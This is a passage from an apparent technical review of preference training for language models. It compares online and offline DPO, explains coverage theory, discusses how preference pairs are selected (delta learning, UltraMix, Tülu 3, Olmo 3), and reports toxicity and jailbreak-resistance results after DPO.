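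The number of labels on new responses matters too. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 labels, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 whatever the number of labels. These figures are averages over five runs on a single protein. The setting was also unusually favourable to online training, because an oracle scored each new sample, whereas language model developers usually have only a reward model, which makes mistakes.

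### Five explanations for the gap

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) investigated what causes the online advantage. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changed only the source of the responses. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena comparisons.

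An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the original pairs in place of human judges. The team trained the offline policies directly on these pairs. For online training, they used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's new responses. Both methods therefore started from the same judgements. The team searched over several settings for offline training but used only one online, which if anything favoured the offline runs.

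On all four tasks, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. Online training generally gave better responses at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The team then tested five explanations:

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online responses are more varied | Train offline on all the responses from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
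| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy at ranking pairs with its win rate | Better ranking did not mean better writing |
| Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline | Imitate the better response in each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
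| The policies are too small | Use 3 or 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | The gap narrowed slowly |

When the team trained offline on the saved responses in their original order, they reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Training on the same responses in random order mostly failed to help. Each batch seems to be useful because it contains responses the policy is likely to write at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that semi-online training does about as well as online training.

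A policy trained offline on pairs of responses from the final online policy improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though those responses were very good. Pairs in which at least one response came from the SFT model worked better than pairs written entirely by later policies. Offline training therefore seems to depend more on how closely the responses resemble what the starting model would write than on how good they are.

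*OffSeeker* (2026), which argues that research agents don't need online reinforcement learning, builds its data this way. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs in total for offline DPO. Agents search and read over many steps, so repeating those attempts throughout training would take a lot of compute.

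Offline policies correctly ranked 60 to 70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset. Online policies ranked them no better than chance but still wrote better responses. DPO and IPO train a policy to rank responses, but this skill evidently doesn't carry over fully to writing them.

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is essential, but they have mixed evidence against coverage, the explanation that online training does better because its responses are more varied. With the imitation loss, training on the shuffled online responses worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, it also closed much of the gap with online training on two of the three tasks tested. Variety seems to explain part of online training's advantage, and how much it explains seems to depend on the loss and model size.

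### Global and local coverage

Theorists define coverage more strictly, as a limit on how much more probable a response can be under a policy than in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use two versions. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, which they take to be the reference model. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

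$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every response $y$, every prompt $x$ and every policy $\pi$ that training could produce. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

The constant limits how much a small average error on the data can grow when the policy changes. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with response A 60% of the time, B 39.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. A reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 1 point. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the error is 0.001 points. For a policy that always gives C, the error is 1 point, or 1,000 times as large, so the constant for global coverage is 1,000.

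If the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 0.1, the policy can give response C at most about 3.7% of the time, so the average error is at most 0.037 points. The local coverage constant is therefore 37, although the data and the reward model are the same.

Offline DPO can't rely on the smaller constant because, unlike online methods with a KL penalty, it never measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. A dataset of 100 pairs sampled from this reference model has an 82% chance of not containing response C. If C is missing, DPO's loss doesn't limit the probability that the policy assigns to it.

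Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on the data. $C$ is the global constant for DPO and the local one for online methods. They also show that without global coverage, a policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly on the shared objective. Unlike the three-response example of Xu and colleagues, their proof holds even when annotators sometimes disagree.

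How much weaker the local condition is depends on the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1, the theorem limits the KL divergence to $2/\beta$, which is 20 when β = 0.1. In the example above, this limit would exclude no policies, because even the policy that always gives response C has a divergence of only 6.9. The limit can exclude policies when responses are long. For example, if each of a response's 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of 139. Even with such policies excluded, the local constant can still be very large.

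To test the theory, the researchers added an online KL penalty to offline DPO. Their method, HyPO, samples responses from the current policy and uses them, unlabelled, only to estimate the KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. Fresh responses can therefore help even when they are not labelled. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so a better KL constraint probably explains only part of the advantage of online methods.

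*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports similar evidence from a chatbot that adjusts audio settings. Offline DPO with a weak KL penalty failed to keep its output in the required format on unfamiliar requests, while GRPO used the right format every time, even with no KL penalty. Local coverage can't explain GRPO's result, since nothing kept its policy near the reference model. The more likely reason is that GRPO lost a point for every format error in its own samples, whereas DPO's pairs didn't penalize such errors directly.

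Fresh sampling can also improve coverage during training. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that if the first batch is large enough, each round of online DPO brings the policy closer to the best one, and the new policy's responses make the next round more informative. Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted error, $C$ the coverage constant and $R$ how far the starting policy may be from the best one. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, offline methods need about $C/\epsilon^2$ labelled pairs, while online DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\epsilon)$. With $C$ = 1,000, $R$ = 7 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, that is 100,000 pairs offline and 4,900 online.

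The proof covers a simplified kind of policy and assumes that an oracle labels every new batch according to the true preferences. If a learned reward model labeled the batches instead, the policy would converge on the preferences that model predicts, including its errors.

### Why the same human judgements can go further

The reward model usually learns from the same pairs as offline DPO, so online training adds no human judgements. Information theory also shows that processing existing data cannot create information about human preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online and offline training should give the same policy under ideal conditions, including exact optimization and a reward model that can represent the same reward functions as the policy.

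They still found a gap between offline and online DPO when they trained policies to summarize Reddit posts using Pythia, a family of small open models. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. With everything else the same, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points, and the lead stayed roughly constant when the researchers used less of the preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same judgements.

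Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, just as checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of judgements may therefore be enough to learn how to judge responses. Online training then uses computing power to train a model to write responses that score well by that learned judgement, while offline DPO has to learn how to write them directly from the preference pairs.

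Several results support this idea. Reward models predicted unseen preferences better than DPO policies of the same size trained on the same pairs. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the online data by adding new prompts barely changed the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from more data alone.

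The idea also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the researchers asked for two-word summaries, and online DPO gained at most about 1 point over offline DPO. In another, they rewarded summaries for overlapping with a particular human-written one, and online DPO gained nothing.

Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the overlap test, the reward model was never given the human summary it was supposed to match, so it may have been too inaccurate to help any online method.

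### When the policy or reward model is too limited

The equivalence of online and offline training can also fail because one of the models can't represent what it needs to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the two-stage approach that PPO follows. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the result depends on which model is too limited:

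| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

With a weak reward model, RLHF loses information that DPO would have learned directly from the preference pairs. With a weak policy, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then find the best policy the model can represent, whereas DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best fit the pairs, which may be a different one. Online sampling doesn't always fix this. In one constructed case, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, and both do worse than RLHF. If the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limits, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both.

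A reward model may also have an advantage when data is limited. The true reward may depend on only a few of the features a model could use, and a reward model can exploit this. But a policy has to predict how each token affects the reward of everything that might follow, which is rarely as simple. For a two-token task with $d$ features, $k$ of which matter, and $n$ preference pairs, Shi and colleagues prove that the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 that matter and a million pairs, $k \log d / n$ is about 0.00007 and $d/n$ is 0.001.

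However, achieving the smaller error requires searching over combinations of features, which would take too long when there are many. For a method that is practical to compute, the guaranteed error in this example is about 0.008, which is worse than DPO's. The proof therefore shows that the pairs contain enough information for a reward model to do better than DPO, but not that ordinary training would find such a model.

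Their experiments fit the theory but are small. They trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on PKU-SafeRLHF. RLHF performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO performed better when they restricted the reward model instead. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, reward models learned the preferences more accurately than DPO, and the gap widened as the number of pairs fell.

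### Algorithm or data?

Researchers differ on whether they treat fresh sampling as part of the method or part of the data. Tajwar and colleagues list it as a property of the method, alongside a loss that makes bad responses less likely. Swamy and colleagues write that only the training data differ between their offline and online runs. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi treat the source of the data as separate from the loss, yet their table of methods labels DPO as offline and PPO and GRPO as online.

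The choice determines how to read the Meta results:

| Change | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO to online DPO | +5.0 | +23.4 | +12.2 |
| Online DPO to GRPO | −0.6 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Offline DPO to GRPO | +4.4 | +19.7 | +16.1 |

If fresh responses count as data, the first row is an effect of data and the second is the effect of the algorithm, so data matter several times as much. If sampling counts as part of the algorithm, the first and third rows are both effects of the algorithm, and both are large. The data would then be only the prompts and the source of the reward, which didn't change between these runs. Even then, the algorithm doesn't always matter more, because switching online DPO from maths problems to chat prompts and their reward model lowered its Math500 score by 23.7 points.

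The replay experiment at Google DeepMind supports classifying fresh responses as data. Offline training on the same responses in the same order produces the same policy as online training, so the update rule can't explain the difference between online and offline results. But nobody could have collected that dataset in advance, because each batch depended on the policy produced by the earlier batches. A developer can't buy such data and has to pay for sampling and a reward model throughout training, so for budgeting purposes online sampling is part of the training procedure.

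Semi-online training weakens that distinction. If generating new responses every 100 updates works as well as sampling constantly, then calling the method one algorithm or a series of offline runs on better data is mostly a choice of wording.

Treating the source of the responses as a third factor, separate from the update rule and the human judgements, makes comparisons between algorithms clearer. PPO's lead over offline DPO in the Allen Institute's study reflects both the update rule and fresher responses. Its lead in helpfulness over iterative DPO on the SafeRLHF data comes closer to isolating the effect of the update rule.

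## Changing the preference pairs while the algorithm stays DPO

Training on fresh responses changes both the data and the training procedure. To measure the effect of the data alone, researchers can keep DPO and change only the pairs. Those who did this in 2025 disagreed about whether a useful pair needs a very good chosen response, a well-placed rejected one, or just a clear gap between the two.

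### The case for better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimizes DPO's loss on a given dataset. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose the two are drawn independently. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, the dataset then has $y$ beating $y'$ in proportion to $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$, and the reverse in proportion to $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. The loss is lowest when the policy's implied odds match these proportions for every two responses, which gives

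$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This holds whether or not the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pan and colleagues infer from this result that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the policy ends up with exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. They argue that rejected responses matter less, because two sets of them can lead to similar policies if they differ only in kinds of response that are rarely chosen.

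However, the formula gives chosen and rejected responses equal weight, and the limit no longer holds at the usual values of β. Suppose the reference model and the rejected responses use bullet points 40% of the time, and the chosen responses 60%. With β = 1, the best policy uses them 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies is raised to the tenth power, and the best policy uses them more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula doesn't imply that it will stop at the chosen responses' 60%.

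The experiments support the claim better than the theory does. Pan and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the version of the Allen Institute's model before preference training. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, and the researchers fixed one side of the pair while varying the other. These are the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs:

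| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

The chosen response affected chat quality much more than the rejected one did, but the difference was small on other tasks. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality, changing the chosen response moved the score by up to 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by up to 2.9. On the other four benchmarks, which cover exam questions, school maths, instruction following and truthfulness, the ranges were 2.9 and about 2 points respectively.

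Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap between them. To separate the two effects, the researchers built datasets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised it by 7.1 and 8.7 points. This comparison is their best evidence, but no dataset had a gap close to zero, so it doesn't show how small a gap is too small.

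Another of their results suggests that the source of a rejected response can matter more than its quality. When the model itself wrote the rejected responses in 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although the average quality of the chosen responses was the same. No change in the quality of the rejected responses had raised the score as much. When the chosen responses were poor, using the model's own responses this way added only 1.9 points.

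### When online DPO becomes imitation

Pan and colleagues also prove that one form of online DPO is nearly the same as SFT. In this form, the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When β is small, every pair has a weight close to one half in DPO's gradient, however the policy orders it. The push against the rejected responses then averages out to zero, because they are samples from the policy itself and its probabilities always add up to one. What remains is

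$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen responses. The second is a weak KL penalty, which comes from the small variation in the weights.

In the matching experiment on UltraFeedback, this kind of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, while further SFT on the chosen responses scored 35.8. On the other benchmarks, the two scored within a point of each other.

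In the online DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used, the chosen responses also come from the current policy and improve along with it. The proof doesn't cover this case, so their large gains from online training don't conflict with the theorem.

### Where the rejected response should lie

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) built their pairs from the starting model's own responses. A common recipe samples about five responses to each prompt and trains on the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. AlpacaEval 2 scores fluctuated or fell when the researchers went from 5 samples to 200, even though more samples should make the chosen responses better and widen the reward gaps.

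To find out why, they treated the rewards for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. From the 200 responses, they took those with the highest and lowest rewards and those with rewards closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven responses. The best results usually came from choosing the response at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pairing scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest. When the chosen response was the same but the rejected one was at μ + σ, the score was only 34.6%.

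Xiao and colleagues call the position μ − 2σ crucial, but their results are closer to Pan and colleagues' than that word suggests. Moving the rejected response from the very bottom to μ − 2σ gained about as much as the 2.9 points by which rejected quality changed the score in Pan and colleagues' study. The loss was large only when the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues' formula also predicts this loss, since the ratio of the two distributions is then close to one, which gives DPO little training signal.

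The exact position of the rejected response doesn't seem to matter much either. Xiao and colleagues finally recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones, as a substitute for the response at μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution, the worst of five lies on average only 1.2σ below the mean, while the worst of 200 lies about 2.7σ below it. Results still improved with more samples, apart from a slight drop for one model at the end. Avoiding the extreme bottom of the distribution may be enough. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but weaker results, which the researchers read as a sign of overfitting.

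### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Neither study tested whether DPO needs good responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO needs only a difference in quality, or delta, between the chosen and rejected responses, even if the model being trained can already write a response as good as the chosen one.

The first experiment used a simple measure of quality, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The policy went far beyond the chosen responses, as in the bullet-point example. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average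 at about 6.

For a realistic test, the researchers used the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data. The original recipe drew on models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate their responses. Geng and colleagues used no judge. They took the chosen response from one small model and the rejected response from a smaller model of the same family. The starting model was again Tülu 3 8B SFT, and the overall score averages eleven benchmarks:

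| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO | Resistance to jailbreaks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The Qwen 3B model was no better overall than the model it helped to train, yet training on its pairs worked as well as training on the original data. Replacing the size-based labels with labels from GPT-4o did not improve the average score. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of these pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9.

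The researchers then tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Gains grew with the gap in GPT-4o's five-point ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B and 14B models, left the trained model worse than before. In both cases DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, which is known as likelihood displacement. Since both responses were much better than the trained model's own, the model may have been unlearning good behaviour.

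Geng and colleagues use a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler model, to show how two weak teachers can help a better student. They represent the student and both teachers as vectors, whose accuracy depends on how closely they point towards an ideal vector. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves it along the difference between the two teachers. This difference points partly towards the ideal, because the better teacher is closer to it. The rest of the difference is error, but in a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles to the student's own error and do little harm. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

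Safety did not follow the overall score. Refusal of plainly harmful requests barely changed with any of the datasets, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, fell with all of them, and most with the Qwen 3B pairs. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the rejected response was probably often the better one in this respect. That doesn't explain the 8-point fall with the Llama pairs, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets share, also contributed.

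### How much of the conflict remains

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues trained the same starting model, so their results are easier to compare. The model scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the Qwen 3B pairs, almost the same as the 36.5 it reached with the best responses that Pan and colleagues had. Qwen 3B scores only 17.8. The comparison is rough because Geng and colleagues used about six times as many pairs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chosen responses limit how well the trained model can perform.

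Thresholds could explain most of the remaining disagreement. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response does matter when the model that wrote it is much weaker than the model being trained, and Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may fall in that range. Pan and colleagues' smallest gap may also already be so wide that widening it further adds little, although the two studies measured gaps on different scales.

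The studies differ on whether training on very good chosen responses works better than training on adequate ones. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, replacing "high" chosen responses with "best" ones added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from improving the chosen responses beyond the model's own level. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference, since the same change added only 0.8 points on Pan and colleagues' four other tests.

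A newer result challenges delta learning. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, and rewrote all the responses with one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data, which came from many models and a language-model judge, raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the rewritten data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several choices of the two models. Six other models with up to 8 billion parameters also did worse with pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B than with the original data, and three of them ended below their starting point.

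Curci and colleagues blame differences in style. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses shows some habit with probability $p_c$ and the other model shows it with probability $p_r$. Looking only at that habit, one could guess which response was chosen with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

In the bullet-point example, this is 60%. When the same two models write every pair, the habit always biases the pairs in the same direction, so more data from those models doesn't average it out. When many models write both the chosen and the rejected responses, much of the bias cancels. Adding more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

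Geng and colleagues had found the opposite on OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 when trained on responses from one pair of Qwen models and 54.8 when trained on the original data. The two studies used different models to write the responses, and most of the models Curci and colleagues trained were smaller or older. Geng and colleagues also used on OLMo the pair of models that had worked best on Tülu. Any of these could explain the conflict, and settling it would require training the same model on both studies' preference pairs.

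### Filtering five datasets into UltraMix

Existing datasets also contain pairs in which the response labelled as preferred seems to be the worse one. Djuhera and colleagues, whose comparison of five datasets ranked the Tülu 3 data first, used Llama 3.3 70B to label each prompt's task, difficulty and quality, and a reward model to score both responses. In the four general datasets, the reward model scored the preferred response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs.

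The reward model is probably wrong in some of those disagreements, and it isn't fully independent, since its training data included UltraFeedback. But in a separate test on HelpSteer3, a newer set of human judgements, removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with its scores raised the average by 0.7 points for a Llama model and 0.4 for a Qwen model. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered the average by 1.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. A wide gap alone is evidently a poor filter, though keeping so few pairs may also have lowered the scores.

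To build their own mixture, UltraMix, the researchers first kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a correct order according to the reward model and a sufficiently high-scoring chosen response. They also removed duplicates. The resulting 170,000 pairs barely beat the Tülu 3 data on Llama, and did worse on instruction following and code, so the researchers added more pairs for specific skills:

| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
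|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First UltraMix | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more maths and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more information requests and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Because they chose the additions after seeing the benchmark scores, the results on these two models somewhat overstate UltraMix's advantage. On each of six other models, UltraMix still beat the larger Tülu 3 dataset, but by 1.1 to 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 and 2.5 on these two.

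The reasons for the gain are less clear, because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to its percentages, the number of maths and coding pairs fell from about 72,000 to 68,000 after 17,000 were added. The same runs may also appear under two names in a table meant to show that UltraMix beats a filter based on reward gaps. The combination of that filter with UltraMix's quality filter is listed with exactly the same scores as the first UltraMix on all fourteen benchmarks, for both models.

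### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used

Developers of complete models have mixed several kinds of pairs. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's team tried DPO, several of its variants and PPO, with responses from their own and other models. They released 272,898 preference pairs, including material from UltraFeedback and from real conversations with ChatGPT. Geng and colleagues report that the team found slightly smaller gains with SimPO than with DPO.

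Tülu 3 is known for its data, but the work also favoured a small change to DPO's loss. The length-normalized version divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, which reduces the bias towards long responses. Curci and colleagues adopted this version because it had outperformed the original in the Tülu 3 work.

The Allen Institute later adopted delta learning for the model family described in *Olmo 3* (2025). For the reasoning models, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far wider size gap than in Geng and colleagues' best pair. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that these pairs complement pairs ranked by a judge.

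The developers then continued training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using a method based on GRPO. This last stage brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. The developers used DPO and GRPO in successive stages, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Good data can also fail for technical reasons. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO on the same Olmo 3 pairs with Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Accuracy fell below that of the SFT model, although the same recipe had not caused this problem in a model without such subnetworks. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between subnetworks, which they had set up for much higher learning rates. With the same pairs and preference loss, DPO then improved the model's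 responses while preserving its reasoning.

### Few of these studies change the algorithm

In the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) criticizes most work in this field for being organized around training objectives and treating data construction as an afterthought. The studies of preference pairs by Pan and colleagues, Curci and colleagues, and Djuhera and colleagues have the opposite gap, because they used only DPO or its length-normalized version. They can show that data matter under DPO, but not that data matter more than the algorithm. Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge in *When Data is the Algorithm* that different training methods need different data.

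Two of the studies did try a second loss, SimPO, which allows a limited comparison:

| Study and benchmark | Change of pairs, with DPO | Change from DPO to SimPO, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, average of eleven | 4.1 (worst to best of four datasets) | −1.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 (usual to recommended pairs) | +2.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Arena-Hard | +2.8 (usual to recommended pairs) | +0.3 |

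Changing the pairs had a larger effect than changing the algorithm each time, and Geng and colleagues searched over SimPO's settings to make the comparison fair. But SimPO is closely related to DPO and also trains offline, whereas the datasets differ widely. A less similar algorithm could have a much larger effect. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, moving from offline to online DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 23.4 points, more than any change of pairs did in the studies above.

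It is also unknown whether SimPO benefits from the same pairs as DPO. Geng and colleagues ran it on only one of their datasets, and Xiao and colleagues ran it only on the usual pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The original SimPO paper reported 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct with just five samples per prompt. With 400 samples, Xiao and colleagues got 49.1% from DPO on their improved pairs, but only 44.6% from SimPO on the usual pairs.

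## Toxicity and refusal after DPO

Geng and colleagues found that preference pairs that raise a model's overall score can also make it less resistant to jailbreaks. Studies of toxic text and refusals show how such results depend on both the algorithm and the pairs. DPO roughly halves toxicity when the pairs are suitable, but with unsuitable pairs it can make a model comply with harmful requests more often, even when every label favours refusal.

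### How DPO lowers toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, to avoid toxic text. They built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The chosen response in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a sentence, and the rejected response was the same model's continuation when a classifier steered it towards toxic wording, so the two differed mainly in toxicity.

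DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. An automated scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 1. The model predicted ordinary text almost as well after DPO as before.

DPO's change was shallow in the sense that the network kept its capacity for toxic text. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had barely changed the weights that promote toxic words. It had made many small changes elsewhere, so the prompts activated these weights less. Amplifying the triggers of just seven toxic neurons returned the toxicity score to 0.458.

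Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer models, using a different toxicity scorer:

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Share of the fall from toxic neurons | After editing, without DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 0.216 |
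| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 0.125 |

To measure the role of toxic neurons, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in the original model to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced at most a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from tiny shifts across the whole network, with slightly more than half of the neurons moving away from toxicity and the others moving towards it.

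The last column shows the effect of imitating these shifts directly by changing the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. This matched or beat DPO without any preference pairs or changes to the weights, but it needed a toxicity classifier trained on labelled comments, and the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence for the merits of either DPO or a particular dataset.

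### Few comparisons between algorithms

Neither study varied the algorithm, and few recent ones compare PPO, DPO, KTO or GRPO on toxicity. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) does, using models trained to be less toxic and more emotionally aware. With equal amounts of data, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. Changing the labels made less difference than changing the algorithm in this study. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.243 when trained for low toxicity alone, and by about 0.146 when trained for emotional awareness alone. However, GRPO also improved emotional awareness only slightly, so it may simply have been trained too little.

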